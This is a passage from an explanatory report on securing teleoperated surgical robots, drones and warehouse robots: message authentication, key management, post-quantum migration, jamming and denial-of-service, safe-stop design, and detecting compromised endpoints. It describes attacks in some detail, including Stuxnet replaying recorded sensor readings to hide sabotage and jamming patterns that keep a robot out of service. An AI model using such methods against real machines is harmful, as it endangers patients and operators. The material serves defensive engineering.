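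Builders can also borrow the protocols that protect websites and internet calls. Websites usually use Transport Layer Security (TLS), which researchers had proposed for the Raven II's message format before the 2015 study. TLS is awkward for live control because it relies on a connection that resends lost packets and holds back later ones until the lost ones arrive. Datagram TLS (DTLS) can check each packet separately, so the robot can skip a lost movement command and use the next one.

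| System | Hides the commands | Usual tag length | Protection against replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDS-Security, set up with SROS2 | Yes, by default | 128 bits | Message numbers |
| MAVLink 2 signing | No | 48 bits | Timestamps |
| TLS 1.3 | Yes | 128 bits | Message numbers |
| DTLS 1.3 | Yes | 128 bits | Message numbers, though the check is optional |

These systems can have flaws. In 2022 Gelei Deng and colleagues reported flaws in SROS2, and Boone and Afghah cite research that found problems with ROS 2's access control and with synchronisation. Access control determines what an authenticated program may do, so a flaw in it mainly helps someone who holds, or once held, a valid certificate, and would not let a stranger with no keys send commands. But it makes it easier for an attacker who has broken into one program on the robot, such as the camera program, to control the motors.

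Boone and Afghah conclude that SROS2 alone does not guarantee security, and recommend adding a program that learns to recognise attacks. Their program correctly classified about 88% of the samples in a data set of attacks on a ROS 2 system, without being trained on labelled examples from that system. Such a program may help detect floods of messages or crashed programs, which an authentication tag cannot prevent. It would be a poor substitute for the tag, because a detector that is wrong about one sample in eight is too inaccurate to filter 1,000 commands a second sent to a robot.

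A designer also has to protect every route to the motors. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) notes that authentication at one layer of a robot's communications does not automatically extend to the next. A four-legged robot may take commands from a handheld controller, a phone app and the manufacturer's cloud service. If the Wi-Fi link requires a password but the program behind it accepts commands from anyone who connects, the password is the only protection. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes one way to add a layer, which is to send all ROS 2 traffic through a virtual private network, an encrypted tunnel between machines. The tunnel keeps out unauthorized machines on the network, but it cannot distinguish between two programs on the same robot.

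### How much delay the checks add

Authenticating commands seems to take so little time that speed is rarely a good reason to leave it out, though designers sometimes omit security checks because they compete with the control software for time. A modern desktop processor has built-in instructions for AES and can encrypt and authenticate more than a gigabyte a second. At that rate, a 100-byte command would take well under a microsecond. With the overhead of handling a small packet, it would take perhaps a few microseconds of the Raven II's 1,000-microsecond control cycle.

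A small, slower processor that runs at 100 MHz and needs 100 clock cycles per byte would take 100 microseconds to process the same command. A designer would have to plan for this delay, which is a tenth of the Raven II's cycle, though a cheap chip with AES hardware would remove most of it.

The operator would not notice either delay. Sabouri reports that 50 to 200 milliseconds of delay is acceptable when a person steers a four-legged robot with a handheld controller. On stairs, however, a delay of 50 milliseconds can make such a robot miss a step and fall. A check that takes 100 microseconds would add only 0.2% of that delay.

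Authentication also adds little data. A 12-byte number and a 16-byte tag add 28 bytes to each packet, or 224 kilobits a second at 1,000 packets a second. That is trivial on a hospital network but could matter on a long-range radio link, which helps to explain why MAVLink uses a shorter tag.

In 2015, Bonaci and colleagues thought that encrypting and authenticating a surgical robot's video would probably slow it down unacceptably. They proposed authenticating all packets as the minimum for any robot on a public network. Their test processor was too old to have AES instructions, which speed up encryption. A processor that can encrypt and authenticate a gigabyte a second would spend about an eighth of 1% of its time on a compressed high-definition stream of 10 megabits (1.25 megabytes) a second, so a new surgical robot has no good reason to send its video unprotected.

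Setting up a session takes longer than checking a command because the endpoints have to exchange several messages and do more computation. The delay hardly matters before an operation, but it can matter if the link fails during one and the surgeon has to wait for a full new exchange. A designer may therefore want to let the endpoints keep their session key through a short break in the connection.

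### Issuing, storing and revoking keys

With authenticated encryption, protecting the commands depends on protecting a key. The console and the robot have to agree on that key without letting an attacker take part. If they set up an encrypted link without checking each other's identity, an attacker can set up one link with the console and another with the robot, then read and change everything sent between them.

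Bonaci and colleagues point out that a teleoperated robot has an advantage because there are usually staff at both ends, who can exchange a secret by telephone or text message and use it to authenticate the link. This works for a field hospital that connects to one surgeon. For a robot that always uses the same console, the manufacturer can install the key in both machines at the factory, or the staff can connect them by cable once.

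Separate shared keys become hard to manage as the number of machines grows. A group of hospitals with 20 robots and 30 consoles would need 600 keys if any console might control any robot. It would need only 50 certificates, one for each machine, plus an authority to sign them. The authority becomes the most valuable target, since anyone who steals its private key can sign a certificate for a console that every robot will accept.

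Authentication is weaker when every machine has the same key, because an attacker who buys one robot and extracts the key can command all the others. Sabouri contrasts Boston Dynamics' Spot, in which each robot has its own cryptographic keys, with Unitree's robots, in which researchers found flaws involving credentials shared by the whole fleet. The survey also describes an attack that could spread by itself from robot to robot over Bluetooth. Even without a stolen key, machines that share one can impersonate each other. If five drones and a ground station share one MAVLink key, any of the drones can sign a message as the ground station.

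A key also has to be hard to guess. Some people create the key from a passphrase. If the passphrase is short, an attacker who records a single signed message can test millions of guesses on another computer. The 8,900-year calculation doesn't apply to this attack, because the guesses aren't sent to the robot. A random 256-bit key prevents it.

Manufacturers can store keys in a chip that uses them without revealing them, so that someone who copies the robot's software does not also get its keys. The chip does not help if the attacker controls the console, because the attacker can then use the chip to authenticate any command.

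Revoking a key is harder than issuing one. If a hospital sells a console or loses a handheld controller that uses a shared key, the staff must replace the key in every machine that shares it. With certificates, they can add the device's certificate to a revocation list, but every robot has to receive the list, and a robot switched on after months in a storeroom will still trust the old console. Certificates that expire soon limit this problem, but those that SROS2's tools create last ten years by default, which is as long as many robots stay in use.

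A short-lived certificate could expire during surgery and cause the robot to reject the surgeon's commands, which is the kind of failure the certificate was meant to prevent. The robot should check certificates when a session starts, warn staff well before one expires, and let an operation that has begun continue.

Mayoral-Vilches, who helped create ROS 2, argues that robot makers take too little responsibility for security and leave the work to their customers. Key management is an example. A factory owner can learn to run a certificate authority, but the manufacturer can do it once for all its customers and deliver robots that refuse commands until someone pairs them with a console. If a manufacturer leaves this work to a hospital that lacks the staff for it, the hospital will probably turn the protection off.

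### The December 2026 warning about encryption

A robot bought today may still be in use in fifteen years, so its encryption has to last. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies warned that AI companies had made discoveries that affect some encryption now in use, but said that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle published a *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). It supports the government's call to move quickly to the algorithms that NIST has standardised to withstand quantum computers, but does not mention any particular weakness.

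The NSA did list the methods that operators should look for in their systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, quotes the list, which includes most elliptic curves but not the larger curves P-384 and P-521. It also omits RSA, an older method that relies on the difficulty of factorising large numbers. Valsorda infers that the popular 256-bit curves, such as P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the list might simply repeat earlier NSA guidance, which already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits.

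Steven Bellovin's view in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) is closer to Valsorda's. He suspects that an AI system has found a method almost good enough to threaten some of the curves, but has made no progress against RSA. Hurst's point about the list is fair, but the agencies also said that the discoveries affect systems in use, so something has changed, although the public evidence does not establish what.

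The list contains only public-key methods, which let two machines that have never shared a secret agree on one, and let an authority sign certificates. AES and the tags in authenticated encryption work differently and are not on the list. The warning therefore applies to how the console and the robot get their key, not to the robot's check on each command.

How much this matters depends on the design. MAVLink 2 signing uses a shared key and SHA-256, with no public-key cryptography, so a drone that received its key by cable is unaffected. SROS2 is more exposed because its tools create P-256 keys. An attacker who could break P-256 could calculate the certificate authority's private key from its public key and issue themselves a valid certificate. The robot would then accept their commands because every tag would be correct.

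The NSA is also worried that adversaries are recording encrypted messages now to decrypt later. For a surgical robot, this threatens confidentiality. Someone who records an operation's encrypted messages in 2026 and breaks the key exchange in 2036 could learn the surgeon's technique, but could not alter the operation. Forgery is a danger only while the robot is in use and still accepts commands authenticated with the broken method. The manufacturer therefore has time to replace the method, if it designed the robot to allow this.

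Some robots may not allow their authentication method to be replaced. A manufacturer often stores the public key that verifies software updates in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite. If that key uses a weak method, an attacker could one day sign a malicious update, and the manufacturer could not fix the problem remotely. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to identify equipment that they cannot update and decide what to do about it. Even a robot that gains a new method remains vulnerable while it still accepts the old one because, as Valsorda notes, authentication is secure only once no vulnerable root of trust remains.

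The replacements are practical for robots. A signature in ML-DSA, the new standard for signing, is at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. Adding one to each of 1,000 commands a second would be a heavy load, but a robot needs the signature only when it sets up a session or installs an update. Where ML-DSA is not yet available, Valsorda recommends P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap.

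In the same week, Anthropic published an attack, found by an AI model, on ML-DSA and ML-KEM, the new standard for agreeing on keys. The attack needs a quantum computer and, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Three companion papers support the security of this family of cryptographic methods. Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run. Both episodes give manufacturers a reason to make algorithms replaceable, so that a robot's security doesn't depend on any one of them lasting as long as the robot.

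US policy is also moving toward quantum-resistant algorithms. Otto reports that new purchases for national security systems must use them from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order has moved the deadline for the rest of the federal government's transition from 2035 to 2030. A manufacturer that sells a robot with a fixed P-256 key after this warning would find it hard to argue later that the problem was unforeseeable.

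### Which of the 2015 attacks would fail

If the Raven II had used authenticated encryption in both directions, with a key that the attacker did not have, the attacks in the study would have gone differently:

| Attack | Result with authenticated encryption |
|---|---|
| Taking over the robot with false packets | Fails, because the tags are wrong |
| Rewriting the surgeon's commands | Fails, but the altered commands are lost |
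| Triggering the emergency stop with a false packet | Fails, if the robot checks the tag before its safety limits |
| Altering the feedback | Fails, but the altered feedback is lost |
| Reordering packets | Still makes the arm jerky |
| Dropping packets | Still works |
| Delaying packets | Still works |

Authenticating commands prevents an intermediary from rewriting them but not from destroying them, so an attack on integrity becomes a loss of availability. This is usually much safer for the patient, because a robot arm that misses some movements is less dangerous than one that a stranger controls. However, the robot's response to missing commands becomes more important.

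These results assume that the key is secret and hard to guess, that the console never repeats a number under the same key, and that the software performs the check correctly. The wolfSSL function that decrypted messages without checking the tag would not have met the last condition. The manufacturer can meet most of these conditions through careful design and testing, and can fix a faulty library with an update, but it relies on the hospital to guard the console.

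By authenticating commands, a manufacturer can therefore prevent the takeover that the researchers carried out in 2015, and could have prevented it then, as long as the attacker controls only the network and neither endpoint. Authentication adds a few microseconds per command on an ordinary computer and about 28 bytes per packet, and the keys need ongoing management.

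## What an attacker can do by delaying, dropping or jamming commands

An authentication tag lets a robot recognise a false command, but it cannot restore a genuine command that never arrives. An attacker can stop messages without a key by cutting a cable, discarding packets at a router they control, flooding a link with junk until genuine packets no longer fit, or drowning out a radio signal with a stronger one. These are all denial-of-service attacks, and the radio version is called jamming.

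Cryptography can limit what the attacker gains. If the console encrypts its packets and makes them all the same size, an intermediary cannot easily pick out the command that opens the grasper, and has to drop packets with little idea of what they contain. Cryptography can also help the robot detect delay. An attacker who holds back every packet for two seconds and then releases them in order will pass the usual checks, because each authentication tag is correct and each sequence number is new. But if the console includes the sending time in each authenticated command, and its clock agrees with the robot's, the robot can discard any command more than, say, 200 milliseconds old. The arm will then not repeat movements the surgeon made two seconds ago, but those commands are lost, as if the attacker had dropped them.

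### The two generals problem

Resending lost messages does not fully solve the problem. Suppose two generals on opposite sides of a city will win only if they attack at the same time. They can communicate only through messengers, and the enemy may capture any messenger. They want a procedure that guarantees that both attack or neither does, and that both attack if every messenger gets through.

No such procedure exists. If one did, we could choose one that needs the fewest messages when all of them arrive. The general who sends the last message hears nothing afterwards, so they cannot know whether it arrived and must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if that message is lost. The generals could therefore leave it out, which contradicts our choice of a procedure with the fewest messages. E. A. Akkoyunlu, K. Ekanadham and R. V. Huber published this result in 1975, in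 a story about gangsters, and Jim Gray gave it its present name in 1978.

The same difficulty arises when a distant surgeon hands control to a surgeon at the bedside. If the bedside console may take over only after each console has confirmed that the other agreed, an attacker on the link can block the handover forever. Designers can avoid this by having the robot alone determine which console is in control. For example, each command from the distant console could extend that console's authority by 100 milliseconds. If commands stop arriving, its authority runs out and the bedside surgeon can take over without waiting for a reply. The distant surgeon may not know this at first, but their commands no longer have any effect.

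### How much random loss a machine can survive

Some machines need a steady supply of messages because they are unstable. A hovering drone that tilts slightly will tilt further unless its controller corrects it. Suppose that an uncorrected error in such a machine grows by a factor a in each time step, and that each measurement reaches the controller with probability λ, independently of the others. In 2004, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues worked out in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* when the controller can still keep track of the machine using a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating a machine's state from noisy measurements.

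If k measurements in a row go missing, the squared error grows by a factor of a^(2k). The probability of k losses in a row is (1 − λ)^k. The average squared error therefore includes a sum of terms of the form

[(1 − λ)a²]^k,

which stays finite only if (1 − λ)a² is less than 1. This means that

λ > 1 − 1/a².

If the error grows by 20% each step (a = 1.2), more than 31% of measurements have to arrive. If it doubles (a = 2), more than 75% have to arrive. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system with a = 1.25, for which the threshold is 36%. The estimation error grew dramatically when 30% of measurements arrived, but not when 40% did.

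The formula is exact for a system with one variable. With several variables, it gives only a minimum in general. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) computes the exact threshold for a very general class of linear systems. Related work found a similar threshold for controllers whose commands may also get lost.

Sending messages more often lets a machine tolerate much more random loss. If its error doubles every second and it sends one measurement a second, more than 75% of the measurements have to arrive to keep the average error from growing without limit. If it sends 1,000 a second, the error grows by only 0.07% between measurements, and just over 0.14% have to arrive, which is between one and two a second. The average error might still be too large for the job.

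### When the attacker chooses the timing

Sending messages more often does not help against an attacker who blocks the link for two whole seconds. The error quadruples in that time, however many messages the machine tries to send. De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, therefore make no assumption about the attacker's strategy. They limit only how often and for how long the attacker can block the link. In any period of L seconds:

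- the attacker starts blocking the link at most η + L/τ_D times;
- the link is blocked for at most κ + L/T seconds in total.

Over a long period, τ_D is the shortest average time between the starts of two blocks, and 1/T is the largest fraction of time for which the link is blocked. The constants η and κ allow for short bursts of more intense attack. While the link is blocked, the machine keeps applying the last command it received. It is certain to remain stable if

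Δ*/τ_D + 1/T < ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂).

Here Δ* is the longest time between attempts to send a message while the link is blocked. It matters because the machine may have to wait that long after a block ends before it tries again. The designer calculates ω₁ and ω₂ from a model of the machine. A measure of the machine's squared distance from its target shrinks at a rate of at least ω₁ when messages arrive and grows at a rate of at most ω₂ when they don't.

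The bound follows from comparing the two. When the machine goes without fresh commands for a fraction f of the time, the distance shrinks in the long run if ω₁(1 − f) > ω₂f, which is the same as f < ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂). The left side of the bound is the largest value f can have.

In De Persis and Tesi's example, ω₁ is about 0.5 per second and ω₂ about 15, so the bound guarantees stability only if the attacker blocks the link about 3% of the time or less. In a simulation, the same system stayed stable under a random attack that blocked the link about 42% of the time. The guarantee is very cautious because it assumes the fastest possible growth throughout every blocked period. But the simulated attack was not designed to do as much harm as possible, so a better-designed attack might destabilize the system while blocking the link for much less of the time.

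Stability in this sense does not guarantee safety. An attacker might block the link for only 10 seconds in every 1,000, or 1% of the time, but an error that doubles every second grows about a thousandfold in those 10 seconds. A drone could hit the ground long before the link came back, even though it would eventually recover in the mathematical model.

### A study of simulated surgery

People can adapt to a bad connection in ways that a simple controller cannot. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh, 2026) measured how well they adapt. Fifteen graduate engineering students used a real surgeon's console to control a simulated robot. In each trial they moved six pegs across a board, passing each one from one grasper to the other in mid-air. A program between the console and the simulator delayed or dropped their commands, using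 statistical models of mobile and wireless networks.

Each student completed three trials with a normal connection and nine with a degraded one, in random order. This gave 180 trials and 1,080 attempts to move a peg. The researchers distinguished scattered packet loss, which came in short bursts, from complete outages that lasted up to three seconds. They also counted recoverable errors, such as collisions and repeated attempts at the same movement. The error count for the normal connection is an average over its three rounds, so that it covers about as many pegs as the other rows:

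| Connection | Seconds per peg | Pegs moved successfully | Recoverable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 22.1 | 99.6% | 14 |
| Packet loss, 10% | 24.4 | 93.2% | 28 |
| Packet loss, 30% | 26.6 | 97.8% | 27 |
| Packet loss, 50% | 36.2 | 95.5% | 34 |
| Delay, 100 ms | 27.1 | 95.6% | 20 |
| Delay, 300 ms | 34.1 | 92.2% | 47 |
| Delay, 500 ms | 47.9 | 92.2% | 75 |
| Outages up to 3 s, 10% loss | 28.9 | 100% | 17 |
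| Outages up to 1 s, 30% loss | 47.4 | 95.5% | 67 |
| Outages up to 2 s, 50% loss | 64.3 | 97.7% | 37 |

When 30% of packets were lost in short, scattered bursts, the students took 20% longer per peg, a difference that was not statistically significant. When about the same share was lost in outages of up to a second, they took more than twice as long as normal. An attacker who can drop only a limited number of packets would therefore do more damage by dropping them in long runs.

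Frequent short outages also caused more errors than longer ones, even though fewer packets were lost overall. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unpredictability, which made it hard for the students to plan their movements. The students also made small test movements during outages to check whether the connection had returned. In a real operation, such a movement could reach the tissue when the link recovers. A robot that stops cleanly when its link becomes unreliable may therefore be safer, though slower, than one that keeps obeying whichever commands get through.

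The success rates are less reliable than the times, because even the worst conditions produced only seven failures in 90 attempts. One student accounted for half of the failures under 10% packet loss. The participants were not surgeons, the pegs were rigid, and the researchers left the video undisturbed. An attack on a real link would probably disrupt the video too, so the study may underestimate the harm. Long delays slowed people down in both this study and the 2015 Raven II experiments.

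### How surgeons operate over long distances

Surgeons now operate on patients so far away that the network can affect the operation. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which five Chinese hospitals randomly assigned 72 patients with kidney tumours or prostate cancer to remote or local robotic surgery. The remote surgeons were 1,000 to 2,800 km away. Dedicated lines with a backup carried their commands and the video, and the average round-trip delay ranged from 20 to 48 milliseconds. A local surgeon could take over from a second console in the operating room.

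The estimated success rate was two percentage points higher with remote surgery, and the 95% credible interval ran from three points lower to 15 points higher. The trial counted a switch to local control as a failure. The result is good evidence that remote surgery works on a well-built network that nobody is attacking. Only 32 patients had remote surgery, too few to measure how often rare network failures occur.

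*The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* describes remote operations between Asia and the Middle East with a round-trip distance of 28,000 km and an average delay of 164 milliseconds. Light in an optical fibre would take about 140 milliseconds to travel that far, so better equipment could not reduce the delay much. ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) reports that a surgeon in Florida operated on a patient 35 miles away in October 2026.

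Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine recommends a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds in telesurgery. *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* describes a team that planned to switch to local control if the delay exceeded this limit. Experienced surgeons waited at the bedside, but the delay stayed well below the limit in both operations, so the team never tested the switch. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* reports that another team had to switch to local control in one of five operations because of a cable problem, without harm to the patient. During another operation, a backup supply kept the robot and the network running through a brief power cut.

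Japan does not currently permit remote surgery without a surgeon beside the patient. *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* (Mori, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) requires the local team to be able to finish the operation alone if communication fails. It also requires the hospitals to use a separate line for the surgeons' conversation, so that one failure does not leave the two teams unable to talk. *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology*, a report of a European hysterectomy, warns that the bedside team may have to manage without any contact with the remote surgeon. Preparing for that is sensible, because an attacker who can block one line may be able to block both.

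### Keeping the link open

A second link is the simplest defence. If two links fail independently and each is down 1% of the time, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. The console can send every command over both, and the robot can use whichever copy arrives first and discard the other as a replay. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* instead describes a system that switches between networks without interruption.

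An attacker can make the links fail together, so the calculation for accidental failures does not apply. Lines from two telephone companies may enter a hospital through the same duct, where one cut would disable both. A cable and a radio link that use different equipment and routes are harder to block at the same time. The hospital is responsible for its network, so the choice of links is largely up to it, though the manufacturer can require two independent connections.

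Rate limits help against floods of junk packets. A one-gigabit link can carry about 1.5 million of the smallest packets a second. If checking a tag took one microsecond, checking all of them would need more than one processor core, and a robot that used the same core for its motors would miss its control cycles. A separate device can discard most of the junk first, and the robot can reserve processor time for its control loop. If the limit relied on the sender's address alone, an attacker could forge the console's address and use up the console's allowance. The robot cannot stop a flood that fills the line before reaching it. Only the network's operator can filter that traffic earlier, or provide a private line that strangers cannot send packets to.

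A radio sender can use spread spectrum, which means spreading a signal over a much wider band than it needs or jumping between frequencies in a secret pattern. A jammer who doesn't know the pattern has to spread their power over the whole band. Cryptography does help with availability here, because a shared key can generate the pattern. De Persis and Tesi cite such techniques as a practical reason to assume that an attacker can block only some messages.

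But the jammer is often closer to the robot than the operator is. In open air, a radio signal weakens with at least the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 km from the robot and the jammer is 100 metres away, the jammer's signal arrives at least 10,000 times stronger for the same transmitter power. If spreading reduces the effect of jamming by a factor of 1,000, the jammer's signal is still at least ten times as strong as the operator's. Sending video makes the link easier to jam, because video needs much of the available bandwidth and leaves less for spreading.

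Russian and Ukrainian forces have avoided radio jamming by flying drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video, so jamming affects neither. But the drone has to carry a heavy spool, can fly only as far as the fibre reaches, and loses contact if the fibre snags or breaks. To stop the drone, an attacker has to damage it or the fibre, which is much harder than switching on a transmitter nearby.

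### Carrying on without the link

A robot that can control itself for a while needs the link less. Feng and Tesi (2017), in *Networked Systems under Denial-of-Service*, analyse a machine whose controller sits beside its motors and uses a model to predict the measurements that go missing. If Δ is the time between attempts to send a measurement, and the controller works fast enough, the machine remains stable whenever

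1/T + Δ/τ_D < 1.

No better guarantee is possible for attacks described in this way, because once the left side reaches 1, an attacker may be able to block every message. If they know when the machine will transmit, they can do this by sending a brief pulse at each transmission and leaving the link open in between.

A distant controller can come close to the same guarantee by sending a series of planned commands for the machine to store and use during a block. Suppose the attacker blocks the link half the time and starts a new block every second on average, the machine tries to communicate every 0.1 seconds, and the burst allowances are η = 1 and κ = 1 second. Feng and Tesi's formula then limits the time between successful messages to

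(κ + ηΔ)/(1 − 1/T − Δ/τ_D) + Δ = 1.1/0.4 + 0.1 = 2.85 seconds.

A store that covers 2.85 seconds would therefore be enough.

This suits a drone on its way to a known destination better than a surgical robot, because no model can reliably predict where a surgeon will cut next. Current robots also depend on people at the bedside for routine work as well as emergencies. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Intervention Robots* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of robots that guide instruments through blood vessels. The robots navigated, while local staff made the first opening into the vessel and did most of the loading and changing of instruments. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a surgical robot could assist when a poor connection causes the most trouble. In their study, about 70% of collisions happened as the second grasper reached for the peg to take it from the first.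 A robot that kept its own instruments apart would help here without making decisions about the operation.

### When stopping is safe

Any store of commands eventually runs out, so the robot needs a safe state, a condition in which it can wait without causing harm. What counts as safe depends on the machine and on what it is doing:

| Machine | Usual response to a lost link | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
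| Warehouse arm | Stop and apply the brakes | A person or load may be trapped |
| Drone with rotors | Hover, return to its starting point or land | The battery runs out, or the landing place is unsafe |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circle or follow a preset route | It cannot stop in the air |
| Surgical robot | Hold still until someone takes over | The patient may be bleeding or may move |

For a warehouse arm, stopping is nearly always the right response, and an attack loses the owner time and money. But the robot must still stop soon enough. A trolley moving at 2 metres a second that waits half a second before reacting to a lost link will travel a metre plus its braking distance before it stops.

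If an aircraft's engines stopped whenever it lost its command link, an attacker could bring it down by jamming the link. The aircraft needs a plan for losing the link that it can carry out alone and that doesn't depend on anything else the attacker can jam. For example, a drone that uses satellite navigation to return to its starting point may not get there if the attacker also jams the satellite signal. An attacker who knows the plan can also trigger it to send the drone to a predictable place.

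Telesurgery systems typically halt the robot when communication fails, according to Zhang and colleagues. Holding still is reasonable if an instrument is clamping a blood vessel, since releasing the vessel could cause bleeding. It is much less safe if the surgeon has just cut a vessel and not yet closed it. Pulling the instruments out automatically could tear tissue. No single response is safe throughout an operation, so the surgeon at the bedside is important.

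### Automatic stops as a target

An automatic stop protects people from a robot that has lost contact with its operator, but it also gives an attacker a way to halt the robot. On the Raven II, false packets triggered a stop. Authentication prevents this, but if the robot stops when it receives no messages, an attacker only has to block the genuine ones.

A jammer can attack a wireless emergency button whether or not the robot stops automatically when it loses the signal. If the robot runs until it receives a stop message, a jammer can keep it running when somebody presses the button. If the robot runs only while it keeps receiving a "safe to run" message, a jammer can stop it at any time. The robot cannot tell whether silence means danger or jamming, so the designer has to choose the less harmful failure. For a warehouse arm, that is clearly the unwanted stop, but it may not be for a machine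 that has to keep moving to stay safe.

An attacker can keep a robot out of use with much less jamming if it takes a long time to restart. Suppose a robot stops after 100 milliseconds without a command and a person needs 30 seconds to restart it. An attacker who blocks the link for 100 milliseconds after every restart can keep the robot out of use almost permanently while jamming only about 0.3% of the time. If the robot waited longer before stopping, this attack would be harder, but the robot would also keep running without an operator for longer. Restarting automatically would get it back to work sooner, but an arm that suddenly moves again could injure someone.

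A better design would slow the robot after a very short gap in commands, hold its position after a longer one, and require a full restart only if the gap lasts for seconds or something else is wrong. After a short hold, a surgeon could resume by pressing a pedal, once the robot has matched its position to the surgeon's hands. The attacker can still interrupt the work, but has to keep jamming to do so, which makes the jammer easier to find.

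These measures let a manufacturer limit how long a robot acts without its operator and make most interruptions harmless, but they cannot guarantee that the operator stays in contact. They also have a drawback in surgery, because the places that would gain most from a distant specialist, such as a remote clinic or a battlefield, have no suitable surgeon of their own, so there may be nobody who can take over when the link fails.

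## What can be done when the robot or the operator's console is compromised

Authentication protects commands only between the console and the robot. If an attacker's software is running on the console, it can make the console send any movement command with a correct tag, and the robot will accept it. The tag shows that a machine with the key sent the command, but not that the surgeon's hands moved. Such an attack passes every cryptographic check, including those that would have stopped the network takeover by Bonaci and colleagues.

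An attacker inside the robot doesn't need the key, because the malware changes the surgeon's command after the robot has checked it. In the attack by Alemzadeh and colleagues, the malware altered motor commands after the Raven II's software had checked them and before they reached the circuit board that drives the motors. The board accepted any command in the right format and could not check whether the control software had approved it. The malware ran without administrator rights and added only about 2 microseconds to a 1,000-microsecond control cycle. A verified kernel would not have stopped the attack, because the malware was already in the program that commands the motors.

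The possible defenses depend on which endpoint the attacker controls. If the attacker controls only the console, the robot's software and sensors still work correctly, so its safety limits still apply. The surgeon may also see the arm move when their hands have not. If the attacker controls the robot's control computer, they may control both the commands that go to the motors and the readings that come back, so the defender needs a safeguard outside that computer.

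Some attackers already have legitimate access. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) describes how, in January 2000, an attacker operated valves in the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland and released a million litres of sewage into a park, a river and the grounds of a hotel. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) cites this as a case of an authorised insider, whom authentication does not stop. It adds that ordinary information security makes no use of the fact that a physical machine's measurements have to be compatible with the physics.

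### Stuxnet

Stuxnet's designers knew that the readings would reveal the attack, so they falsified those too. The plant at Natanz in Iran enriched uranium by spinning a gas at high speed in centrifuges, connected in groups of 164 called cascades. Centrifuges broke so often that the plant had a protection system, which closed valves around a failing centrifuge and released excess gas pressure through other valves. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) explains that Stuxnet contained two separate attacks.

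The earlier attack infected the controllers that ran the protection system. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, dates this version to November 2007 at the latest. The code waited, typically for about a month, until the plant was running steadily. It then recorded the sensor readings once a second for 21 seconds and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves so that gas kept entering the cascade but could not leave. The plant's own control program kept running on the false readings, but its outputs no longer had any effect, and the operators' screens looked normal. According to *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security, the attack closed 330 fast-acting emergency valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade.

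The later attack, from 2009, raised the speed of the rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, which increases the stress on a rotor by about 80%. About a month later it slowed the rotors almost to a stop and sped them up again, taking them through speeds at which they vibrate and may break. Langner found that this attack did not replay recorded readings, although many accounts say that it also did so. Instead, it suspended the program that normally updated the speeds in the controller's memory, so a display that read this memory would have kept showing the last normal values.

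Operators at the Iranian plant got their information about the centrifuges through the same controllers that Stuxnet was using to attack them. Langner points out that staff in the hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down if they had taken off their ear protection. A vibration sensor connected to a separate computer could have raised the alarm automatically. Nobody outside Iran knows how much damage Stuxnet did, and some of the plant's trouble in 2009 may have had other causes.

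### Predicting the next reading

A monitor can look for readings or commands that do not fit the physics. NIST's *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* describes the basic form, in which the monitor builds a model of how sensor readings change over time and looks for departures from it. For many machines, a linear model is accurate enough over short periods:

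x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

Here x(k) is the state of the machine at step k, such as the positions and speeds of its joints, u(k) is the command to the motors, and y(k) is what the sensors should read. The matrices A, B and C describe the machine. The monitor then works as follows:

1. It takes its current estimate of the state and the latest command, and predicts the next reading.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. The difference is the residual.
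3. It raises an alarm if the residual is larger than a threshold.

Suppose a joint is turning at 20 degrees a second and the monitor reads its position every 10 milliseconds. The next reading should be 0.2 degrees further on. If it is 0.9 degrees further on, the residual is 0.7 degrees. An engineer who knows that friction, slack in the cables and sensor noise rarely produce a residual above 0.3 degrees could set the threshold at that level.

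A lower threshold catches smaller attacks but produces more false alarms. The monitor can also add up residuals over time to help detect a small error that persists, but the sum also includes small errors in the model, which persist too.

The monitor can use the same model to check a command before the motors act on it. It calculates where the command would take the machine and blocks the command if the result is unsafe. This is more useful in surgery, where an alarm after the movement may come too late.

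### The 2016 detector for the Raven II

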